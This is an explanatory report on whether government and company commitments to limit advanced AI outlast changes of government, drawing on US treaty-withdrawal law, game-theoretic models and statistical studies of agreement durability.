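# Whether AI governance commitments survive changes of government

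## What it means for an AI commitment to outlast the government that made it

An AI commitment is a promise, legally binding or not, by a government or company to limit or supervise the development of advanced artificial intelligence. Governments and companies have made many since 2023, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities and to set up public bodies with the expertise to check. Some researchers want treaties that would go much further and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model. But the people who make these promises leave office or change their minds, and their successors may owe nothing to the groups that wanted the promises.

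In the United States, one AI commitment clearly ended after the government changed, while it is less clear how far another survived. Donald Trump revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute, a Biden-era office in the Commerce Department that tested AI systems, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a shift of focus towards the commercial potential of AI. But the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* still lists voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks among the office's duties, and FedScoop judged its primary role to be "more or less the same".

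That counts as survival if the commitment was to keep a public body able to test powerful models, but the case for survival is much weaker if the commitment was to keep one whose first concern is safety.

### Staying in force, complying, and doing any good

Compliance means doing what a commitment requires. Durability is how long the commitment stays in force with its parties complying, counted across changes of government. Effectiveness is separate from both, and means that the commitment lowers the risk it addresses.

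A commitment that requires nothing can last indefinitely, and every government can comply with it. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the parent treaty of the later climate agreements, included an aim for richer countries to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States insisted that the aim not be legally binding, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, so no government could breach the treaty by missing it.

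A limit on AI could also fail to stop AI from advancing even if every party complies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement built around a compute cap, an upper limit on the computing operations used to train a model. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under such a cap because better data and better algorithms also raise performance. Models under the cap could become steadily more capable for years.

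Commitments mostly fail through exit or erosion. Exit is formal withdrawal or repeal. Erosion is loss of effect without exit, which happens when officials stop enforcing the commitment, reinterpret it, delay it, or leave a threshold in place after the technology has moved past it. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* measures the reliability of US agreements by years in force. That is reasonable for a study of thousands of agreements, but it misses erosion because it counts the years when an agreement is ignored. In 2025 the United States was still a party to the UNFCCC, but it stayed away from key meetings and did not file a mandatory report on its greenhouse gas emissions. Just Security called it a de facto non-party. The United States gave formal notice of exit only the next year.

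The failures take at least six forms:

- Withdrawal: the United States gave notice under the Paris Agreement on climate change on 27 January 2025 and was out a year later, by the dates in the United Nations' *Paris Agreement* (2025) notice.
- Repeal: Australia's parliament abolished the country's carbon price in 2014, two years after it began and one year after a change of government.
- Expiry: New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, ran out in 2026 after a single five-year extension.
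- Non-enforcement: in 2020 the Trump administration left the Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' warning that a 2019 statute required, and Congress took no formal action, as the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) recounts.
- Reinterpretation: in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty that would have allowed it to test space-based defences.
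- No domestic law: the United States signed the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and no president ever sent it to the Senate.

### Seven legal forms and how to undo them

Americans who want to bind their successors on AI can choose among seven main forms. By reputation, this is their order from easiest to hardest to undo:

| Form | Who can end it | Procedure | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | The company | A new policy, or silence | Same day |
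| Political commitment | Any participant; for the US, the president | An announcement | Same day |
| Executive order | The sitting president | A new order | Same day |
| Agency rule | The agency; Congress, if the rule is recent | Public notice, comments and a reasoned new rule; or a vote of both houses and the president's signature | Often a year or more; months through Congress |
| Executive agreement | In practice the president | Notice under the agreement's terms | The notice period (one year for Paris) |
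| Statute | Congress with the president, or two thirds of both houses over a veto | A new act | Months at best, often never |
| Article II treaty | In practice the president | Notice under the treaty's terms | The notice period (one year for NATO and the UNFCCC) |

A political commitment is a promise between governments, or between governments and companies, that creates no legal obligation. The Commerce Department's voluntary agreements with AI developers are political commitments. The U.S. government viewed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran the same way. That deal is one of the two test cases in the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. Trump ended American participation in the deal with a speech in May 2018.

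Executive orders legally bind the agencies that receive them, but a president may amend, rescind or revoke any predecessor's order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* notes. Some orders change with the party in power. New presidents revoked a requirement that federal contractors post notices about union dues in February 1993, restored it in February 2001 and revoked it again in January 2009, each time within weeks of taking office.

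An agency rule is slower to reverse because the agency has to repeat the public procedure it used to make the rule and give reasons that will stand up in court. A policy that the agency issued only as a statement has much less protection, even if its content is the same. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS* makes the general point that how easily a policy can be reversed depends on how the earlier administration issued it. Statutes differ because no president can repeal one alone.

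The remaining two forms are international. An Article II treaty, named after the relevant part of the Constitution, needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present. The president makes an executive agreement without that vote, either under authority from Congress or on the president's own authority. Nyarko notes that international law classes both as treaties and that both are equally binding.

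An Article II treaty is the hardest form of commitment to make, but a president can end it alone. Repealing an ordinary statute takes Congress, so a statute is harder for the next president to end. Nyarko found that treaties last longer than executive agreements, and attributes this to the political difficulty of winning the Senate's consent. If that is right, the two-thirds vote is evidence of how committed the president was at the start, and offers little direct protection against a later president who wants to leave.

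### Why a president can leave a treaty without the Senate

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but not how it leaves them. The Congressional Research Service has traced how practice filled that gap. In 1798 Congress declared that four treaties with France no longer bound the country. For most of the nineteenth century, presidents ended treaties on instructions or with permission from Congress, or got its approval afterwards. In 1899 William McKinley's administration ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland without Congress. Calvin Coolidge's did the same with an anti-smuggling convention with Mexico in 1927, and over the twentieth century unilateral withdrawal by presidents became the norm.

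In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can end a treaty without Congress. Jimmy Carter had moved to end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan on his own, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district court held that Carter needed Congress's approval, but the court of appeals reversed that ruling. The Supreme Court then ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought it raised a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to resolve. Justice Lewis Powell voted to dismiss on the narrower ground that Congress as a body had taken no formal action against the president.

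No Supreme Court ruling gives presidents the power to withdraw from treaties without Congress. They have it because they use it, Congress rarely objects, and judges decline to intervene. When 31 members of Congress sued over George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, a court dismissed the case.

In 2020 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, arguing that only the president has the power to withdraw from treaties, so Congress cannot even require advance notice. In 2023 Congress barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service believes this is the first statute of its kind, and nobody has tested it. The Service thinks courts might now be more willing to hear such a dispute, but a plaintiff would still have to show a personal injury, which members of Congress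 have often failed to do.

Legal scholars disagree about when a president should be able to leave an international agreement without Congress. Koh's *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) defends a "mirror principle," under which leaving an agreement should, barring exceptional circumstances, take as much participation from Congress as entering it did. The mainstream view, in Just Security's summary, is that the president may withdraw without Congress if international law permits it and neither a statute nor the Senate's resolution of consent has set limits. Drafters of an AI treaty could therefore ask the Senate to write a limit on withdrawal into its resolution, though a determined president might not respect it, given what happened to the Open Skies warning period.

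Senate approval of a treaty can do little to hinder a later exit, as the UNFCCC shows. The Senate approved it in 1992 by voice vote, with no opposition. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), a White House memorandum of 7 January, ordered the withdrawal on the president's authority. The United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026, and its exit takes effect on 27 February 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The Paris Agreement, which never went to the Senate, has the same one-year wait.

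The Senate's 1992 consent to the climate treaty may matter more for rejoining it. Just Security argues that the consent still stands, so a future president could use it to rejoin in 90 days. But E&E News' *Trump quits pivotal 1992 climate treaty* reports that some legal experts think the consent does not last indefinitely.

Parliamentary systems divide power over treaties differently. In Britain, ministers make and end treaties under the royal prerogative, acting in the Crown's name. Since 2010 the House of Commons has been able to block the ratification of most treaties, but it has no equivalent power over withdrawal. The main check on ministers is domestic law. A treaty changes British law only once Parliament has passed an act, and in 2017 the UK Supreme Court held in the *Miller* case that ministers could not use the prerogative to start leaving the European Union, because leaving would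 remove rights that Parliament had enacted. Parliament then passed the necessary act in about seven weeks. A British government with a solid majority can usually leave a treaty and repeal the law behind it, so a statute protects a commitment less in Britain than in the United States when the president faces a hostile or evenly split Congress.

### Leaving under international law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets out the international rules. The United States never joined it, but governments and courts treat much of it as customary law that binds every state.

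Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty in whatever way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the parties agree. Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state with that right must give at least twelve months' notice. Article 62 lets a state leave because of changed circumstances only if the change was fundamental and unforeseen, the old circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot invoke a change that its own breach caused.

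The convention does not list a change of government as a ground for leaving a treaty. A treaty binds the state, so each new government inherits it. In 1977, for example, Hungary's communist government agreed with Czechoslovakia's to build a system of dams on the Danube. In May 1992, after the fall of communism, an elected Hungarian government cancelled the treaty with six days' notice, citing political upheaval and new environmental knowledge, among other things. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the cancellation had no legal effect and that states may plead changed circumstances "only in exceptional cases". It also held that the treaty had passed to Slovakia when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist. The treaty therefore remained in force, but the court found that both sides had failed to comply with it.

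Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The Danube ruling makes that doubtful, because negotiators who worry about outsiders and rapid technical progress from the start can hardly claim later that they did not foresee them. An AI treaty with no exit clause would probably be very hard to leave lawfully. Governments that understand this will want an exit clause before they sign, and any later government can then use it.

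### Change without an election

Elections are only one source of change in domestic politics. Leaders also die, lose a party struggle or hand over to a chosen heir, which is how power passes in China and other states without competitive national elections. Opinion can also shift within a single government or in the same leader over time. Trump's first administration stayed in the UNFCCC and, according to Just Security, took a constructive part in its proceedings, but his second decided to leave.

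North Korea changed its position on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty both under the same leader and after a change of leader. It gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, under Kim Il Sung, but retracted it before it took effect. In 2003, under his son Kim Jong Il, it again announced its withdrawal, citing hostile American policy. Finke notes that many other parties do not recognise that withdrawal, and that some states, including the United States, regard North Korea as in violation of the treaty.

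## What theory predicts about promises inherited by a new government

A government can come to regret a promise even if nobody in it has changed their mind. Economists call it time inconsistency when the best policy to promise today is not the one the government will want to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built there, and people would stay away if they believed the government would never pay for dams and levees. But they know the government will think the houses worth protecting once they are there, so they go ahead and build, and the army's engineers then put up the dams.

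Patents have the same problem. The promise of a temporary monopoly encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, the public gains more if anyone may copy it.

The government in these examples goes wrong by choosing the best action at each moment, given what has already happened, even if it is well informed and honest. What people do today depends on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. By tomorrow they have already acted, so the government no longer has a reason to consider how those expectations affect their behavior. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that this can happen even when every household has the same tastes.

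Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration alters expectations at once, before the new officials have done anything. The prospect of a change can presumably do the same. If one party supports a limit on AI and the other promises to repeal it, the limit may lose some of its effect well before the vote. Kydland and Prescott recommend fixed rules over case-by-case discretion, but they also observe that nothing makes future policymakers consider how their choices affect what people do now. One attempt to fix that is to give decisions to an independent body, as many countries have done by letting central banks set interest rates.

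### Foreign partners and domestic groups

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which leaders bargain both with foreign governments and with parties, agencies and interest groups at home. A country's "win-set" is the set of possible agreements that would get enough domestic support, and a deal has to fall within both countries' win-sets. Support can mean a vote in the Senate, but it can also mean the cooperation of an army or of labour unions, so autocracies have win-sets too.

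Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and Jimmy Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil. In each government, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was too weak to get it without the summit. The Germans and Japanese carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, so he could have taken the benefits and done nothing. He kept his promise, and Putnam thinks he did so partly because breaking it would have caused political and diplomatic damage.

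Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which leaders break a deal because they gain by breaking it, from involuntary defection, in which they cannot deliver because they lose at home. His theory is about ratification, but it extends naturally to promises that one government inherits from another. A new government usually answers to a different supporting coalition, the groups whose backing keeps a leader in office. A deal can therefore be inside the win-set (the set of deals that could be ratified at home) when one government signs it and outside when the next takes over.

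Putnam argues that a country's win-set, the range of deals it could ratify at home, shrinks when having no agreement would do it little harm. Leaving a treaty often does a country more harm than never joining, because it may also lose its partners' trust. A new government might therefore keep a deal that it would never have signed.

How far the win-set moves depends partly on how many groups a leader needs for support. Rosendorff and Smith (2015), in *Domestic Political Determinants of the Onset of WTO Disputes*, model a country with three districts, each with its own industry. A democratic leader needs support from at least two districts, while an autocrat needs only one. Any two majorities of three districts have at least one district in common, so a new democratic leader always shares some supporters with the old one, while a new autocrat may share none. Rosendorff and Smith therefore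 expect trade policy to shift less when democracies change leaders than when autocracies do. This would help an AI limit survive only if the shared supporters care about it.

### A repeated game with elections

A small worked example can illustrate how elections in one country weaken compliance in another. The numbers are invented. Countries A and B have agreed to limit AI development, and each government decides once per term whether to comply. A's payoffs for one term are:

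| | B complies | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| A breaks the deal | T = 5 | P = 1 |

Country A does best by breaking the deal while Country B complies, and worst by complying when B does not. Without an agreement, each country gets a payoff of 1. A values the next term at 90 percent of the current one, so its discount factor, δ, is 0.9. If either country breaks the deal, there is no agreement from then on.

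Suppose first that B is perfectly reliable. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith, 2000) gives the standard condition for cooperation, δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The threshold here is 0.5, which δ comfortably exceeds, so A complies.

Now suppose that each term there is a 40 percent chance (q = 0.4) that B's next government breaks the deal for good. All payoffs below are relative to having no agreement. Complying gives A R − P = 2 this term. Next term, there is a 60 percent chance that A faces the same choice again. Otherwise B ends the deal, and A gets L that term. If B announces its exit in advance, A can stop complying at the same time, so L = 0. If the exit is a surprise, A spends a term complying alone, so L = S − P = −1.

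If W stands for the total value of complying, then W = R − P + δ[(1 − q)W + qL]. Breaking the deal gives A an extra T − P = 4 this term and nothing afterwards. Solving for W, A does at least as well by complying if:

(R − P + δqL) / (1 − δ(1 − q)) ≥ T − P

With notice, the left side is 2/0.46, or about 4.35, which is more than 4, so the deal holds. Without notice, it is 1.64/0.46, or about 3.57, so the deal fails. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of risk.

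| Chance per term that B's next government breaks the deal | Value of complying, with notice | Value of complying, without notice | Value of breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.00 | 20.00 | 4 |
| 20% | 7.14 | 6.50 | 4 |
| 40% | 4.35 | 3.57 | 4 |
| 50% | 3.64 | 2.82 | 4 |

When the deal fails at 40 percent, A's government has not changed and B's current government has complied throughout. A breaks the deal because B's next government may well end it, and A would rather collect 5 now than risk getting 0 later. B's government can make the same calculation about A's elections.

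A notice requirement raises the risk the deal can withstand from about 36 percent per term to about 44 percent. This modest improvement depends on B's new government actually giving notice. If it breaks the deal in secret, A gets no warning, so A also needs some way to check on B.

A's own elections also matter. Suppose A's leaders have an even chance of losing office and care only about what happens while they hold it. They then value the next term at 0.45 instead of 0.9. That is below the 0.5 threshold, so they would break the deal even with a perfectly reliable partner.

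The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because countries sometimes rejoin agreements they have left. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. If B might return after an exit, A gains more from complying.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Partners can encourage such returns by punishing the leader rather than the country. McGillivray and Smith study a strategy in which a country refuses to cooperate with a foreign leader who has cheated until that leader leaves office, then starts afresh with the successor. In one of their examples, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after it refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When King Hussein died in 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, though there was little sign of a change in Jordan's policy.

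Citizens can end this kind of punishment by replacing their leader. They will do so if the benefits of restored cooperation outweigh the burden of removing the leader. This gives leaders who want to keep their jobs a personal reason to comply. In McGillivray and Smith's numerical example, sustaining cooperation through ordinary punishment requires a discount factor of at least 0.5. Punishing leaders lowers that minimum to 1/11, or about 0.09, if holding office is worth 10 to a leader and a period of mutual cooperation is worth 3. Their later article, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, extends the argument to governments that can choose how much to cooperate and cannot observe each other perfectly. In that model too, leaders who are easy to replace can make deeper and more reliable commitments.

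A threat to punish a country until its leader leaves works only if citizens know that the punishment will end then. Writing for the Hoover Institution, Smith complained that American threats lost force because people in the target countries did not know this.

The strategy is most useful when a leader cheats, wants to stay in office and is easy to remove. It also means a new government that wants to honour an old promise does not suffer for its predecessor's behaviour.

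But giving the successor a clean slate can reduce what a country loses by breaking a deal. McGillivray and Smith acknowledge that voters might want their leader to cheat, because they could enjoy the gains and then restore cooperation by replacing the leader. In the worked example above, voters benefit from this whenever the loss from removing a leader is less than T − R, which is 2. McGillivray and Smith think fear of losing office will usually stop leaders from cheating. That fear does not apply to an American president in a second term, who cannot run again. If such a president breaks a deal and the partner forgives the successor, the country gets 5 for one term and then goes back to 3.

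The theory also assumes that a leader who loses office never returns, but Donald Trump returned in 2025. It further assumes that everyone in a country wants the same thing from an agreement, so it fits a leader who cheats on a popular agreement better than one who won an election by promising to leave it.

McGillivray and Smith find that leader-specific punishment makes cooperation easier only if both leaders are easy to remove. Otherwise, the condition for cooperation is the same as without it. Chinese citizens cannot vote their leader out, so leader-specific punishment would probably add little to an agreement between the United States and China.

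### Who defends a promise at home

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why some groups defend their interests better than others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake will often organise, while in a large group whose members each gain a little, most people leave the work to others. Putnam similarly expects that when a treaty's burdens or benefits are concentrated, the people most affected have special influence over its ratification.

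A limit on AI looks hard for its supporters to defend. The costs fall mainly on a few developers, their investors and their chip suppliers. The benefit is a lower risk for everybody, and nobody can identify a disaster that the limit spared them. Olson's theory therefore predicts well-organised opponents and scattered supporters, even if most people favour the limit.

Policies can change this balance over time. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that "new policies create a new politics", and Paul Pierson and others later developed this idea, called policy feedback. A public pension, for example, creates pensioners who vote to keep it. People also make plans and investments around a policy, and these lose value if a later government repeals it.

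Restrictions usually create fewer supporters than pensions do, but they can create some. A law requiring outside testing of AI models would create a testing industry, and developers that had already paid to comply might want new rivals to face the same costs. These constituencies (organised groups that gain or lose from a policy and act politically on it) would take time to form, while the companies being restricted already exist. A restriction is therefore likely to be most vulnerable in its first few years, and the first election may come before it has many defenders.

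George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) argues that a policy is generally harder to change when more people or bodies, such as a president or a chamber of parliament, must agree to the change, and when they disagree more with one another. These obstacles protect a limit on AI once it is law, but they also make it harder to pass and to update, so it may gradually lose its effect even if it is never repealed.

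Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) explains why politicians sometimes deliberately limit what their successors can do. Officials who expected to stay in power could give an agency broad discretion and tell it what to do. If they expect to lose power, they worry that their opponents will use that discretion, so they write detailed rules, deadlines and procedures into the law, even though this makes the agency clumsier and limits their own control over it. Opponents also help design the agency, and they ask for features that will weaken it.

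The prospect of losing office can thus make foreign partners trust a government's promise less, as in the repeated game, but it can also give that government a reason to entrench the promise. Entrenchment in Moe's sense, through detailed rules, may suit AI badly because such rules are hard to keep up to date in a fast-moving field.

### Whether one government should be able to bind the next

A serious objection to all this is that voters who elect a new government to change AI policy have a fair complaint if the old one has made change impossible. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the dead have no right to govern the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that every law should lapse after 19 years, in effect giving each one a sunset clause, or fixed end date. Moe's theory strengthens the objection. If officials entrench policies because they expect to lose, they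 may be protecting policies that voters are about to reject.

Madison replied that some debts benefit the people who inherit them, so it is fair to ask those people to help pay. He also warned that if laws kept expiring, nobody could rely on them and people would have less reason to work and invest for the long term. The theory of time inconsistency supports Madison. A government that cannot bind its successors has less to offer other countries in negotiations, and those successors will have the same problem.

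Another reply is that governments bind their successors whatever they do. A government that allows an irreversible AI disaster constrains later voters more than any statute could. But the strength of this reply depends on how likely the disaster is, which the parties often disagree about. Opponents of a limit can also point out that the limit does irreversible harm if it delays a medical treatment and people die waiting for it.

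The objection is much weaker against rules that slow change than against rules that prevent it. Notice periods, public hearings and a duty to give reasons let a new majority get its way if it persists. Permanent limits on AI are harder to defend, particularly if they rest on one government's reading of uncertain evidence. They also face a practical problem. Finke expects governments to change their assessment of AI faster than in other areas, which gives them another reason to insist on an exit clause.

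### What may be different about AI

The worked example kept the gain from breaking the deal fixed at 5. With AI, that gain may grow while a limit is in force, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a country that breaks the limit later can advance further and faster. In the example, a deal with a perfectly reliable partner holds until the gain exceeds 21. With a 40 percent risk of exit each term, and with notice, the deal fails once the gain passes about 5.35, so a small increase from 5 could end a deal that would otherwise survive elections.

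If both governments know in advance when the temptation to break the deal will become too large, the deal may fail much sooner. In the term before, they know the deal is about to end, so complying gives them an extra 2 and breaking gives them an extra 4. The deal therefore fails then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier term. This is less of a threat in practice because nobody would know the date.

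*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a related problem, in which two countries pause AI development while one is six months behind the other. Both keep adding computing power during the pause. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but if it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to notice and respond to a restart, so deterring the follower takes more monitoring. After month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

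The payoffs in Gan's model stay fixed, but cheating becomes more attractive over time because the cheater is increasingly likely to get away with it. The agreement fails at month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring moves that date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost means the agreement never works. Gan presents these figures as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. Still, 18.9 months is less than half of an American presidential term, so an AI agreement could fall apart under the leaders who signed it, before any successor could leave.

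*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) finds similar problems with a possible US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Penalties that look large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer and stronger. A promise that is credible from today's officials may also stop being credible when other people could soon replace them. And countries usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, which only works if the injured country can respond later. If breaking an AI agreement gave one side a decisive and permanent lead, the other side might never be able to punish it.

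Even a smaller lead would make leader-specific punishment less attractive. A new government can stop its predecessor's AI projects, but the country keeps what it learned from them, so its partner would restart cooperation from further behind.

Companies may wait for the next election instead of adapting to a limit. Finke describes this behaviour under agreements with a fixed end date. Developers who are confident that governments will not renew the agreement can spend the remaining time preparing to expand, and lobbyists can organise around the end date. An election can have the same effect even if the agreement has no end date.

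If companies expect the next government to lift a limit, that expectation helps to bring about the repeal, as in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example. The companies have reason to buy chips and build data centres that would pay off fully only without the limit. When the new government takes office, expensive equipment is underused, and repeal would immediately benefit its owners and local workers.

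Such building could also weaken an international agreement directly. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during the pause. If it doubled every three months, cooperation would stop being worthwhile after month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Some of this growth would happen anyway, because companies need chips to serve their customers. But companies have much less reason to build in anticipation of repeal if both main parties support the limit, since a new government would then be unlikely to repeal it.

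## Statistical studies of agreements after changes of government

AI agreements are too few and too recent to study statistically, so the closest evidence comes from thousands of older agreements on subjects such as defence, trade, extradition and coffee. Researchers have used these to test whether formal treaties last longer than other agreements, and whether countries are less likely to keep their promises after power passes to a leader with different supporters.

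### How much longer treaties last

Nyarko studied 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, using *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's annual list. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. About 5 percent of the agreements were Article II treaties and the rest were executive agreements. A fifth of all the agreements had ended by 2012, on average after 7.3 years.

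Nyarko used survival models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate the risk that an agreement still in force will end in the next year. Comparing average lifetimes would be misleading, because an agreement signed in 2010 has had little time to end. A survival curve shows the share of agreements expected to last at least a given length of time, starting at 100 percent and dropping as agreements end.

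Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements even after Nyarko adjusted for the subject, the partner country, the president who signed and that president's support in the Senate. In any given year, a typical treaty's risk of ending is about 30 percent of a typical executive agreement's. The working paper gives the treaty a 0.15 chance of ending during the period and the executive agreement a 0.50 chance, but these figures overstate the probability because they are cumulative hazards, which add up the risks from each year and can go above 1. Converting each cumulative hazard H to a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H) gives about 14 percent and 39 percent.

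Nyarko's 2019 article still concludes that treaties last longer, but its abstract compares them specifically with executive agreements authorized by Congress.

The "typical" agreement in the working paper is a defence agreement with Mexico from Ronald Reagan's presidency, because defence, Mexico and Reagan were the most common values in the data. Only 1 percent of defence agreements were treaties, so the estimate for a defence treaty depends heavily on treaties about other subjects, such as extradition.

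The data also end in 2012, so they miss several important exits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the UNFCCC were all in force for the United States that year, which makes them survivors by Nyarko's measure. Trump later withdrew from both arms control treaties and gave notice that the United States would leave the UNFCCC.

If treaties outlast executive agreements because Senate consent is hard to win, the gap should be largest when the president has little support in the Senate. Nyarko found only a small difference in that direction. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27 percent of an executive agreement's when the president's Senate support was low, and about 31 percent when it was high. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. No president in the period could get a treaty through without votes from the other party, so the data contain few cases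 in which consent was easy to win.

### Short agreements and long cooperation

Many agreements end as the parties planned. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko's method treats agreements that expire on schedule the same as those a government abandons.

Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering 1925 to 2004, and found that most had an end date. Among the 76 that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have one, and more likely to deal with matters whose future costs and benefits were hard to predict, such as trade in farm goods. The United States and Taiwan, for example, had continued their cooperation on American farm exports through four successive short agreements by 1967, with different goods and quantities each time.

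Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilise the price. Importing countries helped to enforce the quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to expand. A fixed term made the deal possible because both sides could accept quotas that they would soon renegotiate. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that time Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

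Koremenos thinks the United States would probably have refused to join a permanent coffee agreement. It was willing to depart from free-market principles temporarily because it feared that Latin American economies would collapse during the Cold War. The coffee agreements arguably also required more of their members than some permanent treaties do. Koremenos suggests that the coffee quotas were a bigger change from what governments were already doing than the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date.

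Treaties do stay in force longer than executive agreements, as Nyarko found, but this is weak evidence that they bind later governments better, because the two kinds of agreement may differ in planned length. Nyarko partly addresses this by comparing agreements on the same subject, such as farming. Agreements on the same subject can still have different planned lengths, though, and Koremenos's sample suggests that the executive agreement will usually be the shorter one. The true effect of choosing a treaty is therefore probably smaller than Nyarko's estimate.

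Koremenos finds that executive agreements and end dates are correlated, but she does not test whether treaties still last longer than executive agreements once planned length is taken into account, so her finding does not rule out that effect. Negotiators may also choose a short term because they doubt that a partner will keep a longer promise. A better test would count only early exits, or compare only agreements without end dates.

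Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the list also does not record who ended an agreement or why. The United States may have left, its partner may have left, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one.

Swaine also doubts that presidents choose treaties to show foreign partners that they are serious. US senators insisted on the treaty form during the negotiations over two nuclear weapons agreements, SALT II and the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty. If senators mainly insist on it for agreements with large and lasting effects, those agreements might have lasted just as long in another form.

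Koremenos's argument applies well to AI, because few subjects are harder to predict. A series of short AI agreements could keep limits up to date, as the coffee agreements did with quotas. But a new government that dislikes a short agreement can let it expire, which is easier than announcing an exit. Brazil and its rivals renewed their cooperation because each still gained from it, and the members of an AI agreement would need the same reason to renew each time.

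### When a new leader has different supporters

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, avoided the problem of planned expiry by counting only early endings of bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They recorded whether each new leader relied on different domestic groups for support than the previous leader, which in a democracy usually means a change of party. Nondemocracies broke alliances early more often when the leader's supporting groups changed, but the study detected no such effect in democracies.

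*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes 2022) extended the comparison to votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. It covers leadership changes worldwide from 1918 to 2018, according to Rice University's *New Rice book*. Democracies were again steadier in alliances, UN votes and sanctions. Trade policy was more likely to change under a leader with different supporters, in both democracies and nondemocracies.

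Leeds and Mattes attribute the steadiness of democracies to how they choose leaders and make policy. A leader who needs votes from much of the country has less reason to overturn everything, and legislatures and other bodies can obstruct changes. In the United States, those obstacles are weak when a president wants to leave an agreement, as the law on treaty withdrawal shows. The average for all democracies may therefore overstate how reliable American promises are. Mattes (2023), in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, discussed the findings in light of the changes from Obama to Trump to Biden, but the data include only the first two years of Trump's first term and none of his second.

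McGillivray and Smith (2004) studied trade between pairs of countries in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*. They found that in democracies and other systems where leaders need broad support, trade stayed roughly constant whether or not the leader changed.

Rosendorff and Smith examined the complaints that governments filed at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In autocracies, a change of leader greatly increased the risk of a new dispute, whether the country was making the complaint or facing it. In democracies, a change of leader did not increase the risk and may have reduced it. Their explanation is that democratic leaders protect many industries a little, while autocrats protect a few heavily. When an autocrat loses power, protection can switch from one industry to another, and foreign exporters notice the change.

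Disputes can increase under a new leader who is not breaking more promises. Some new autocrats file complaints about old foreign barriers because the barriers hurt their supporters, which their predecessors did not care about.

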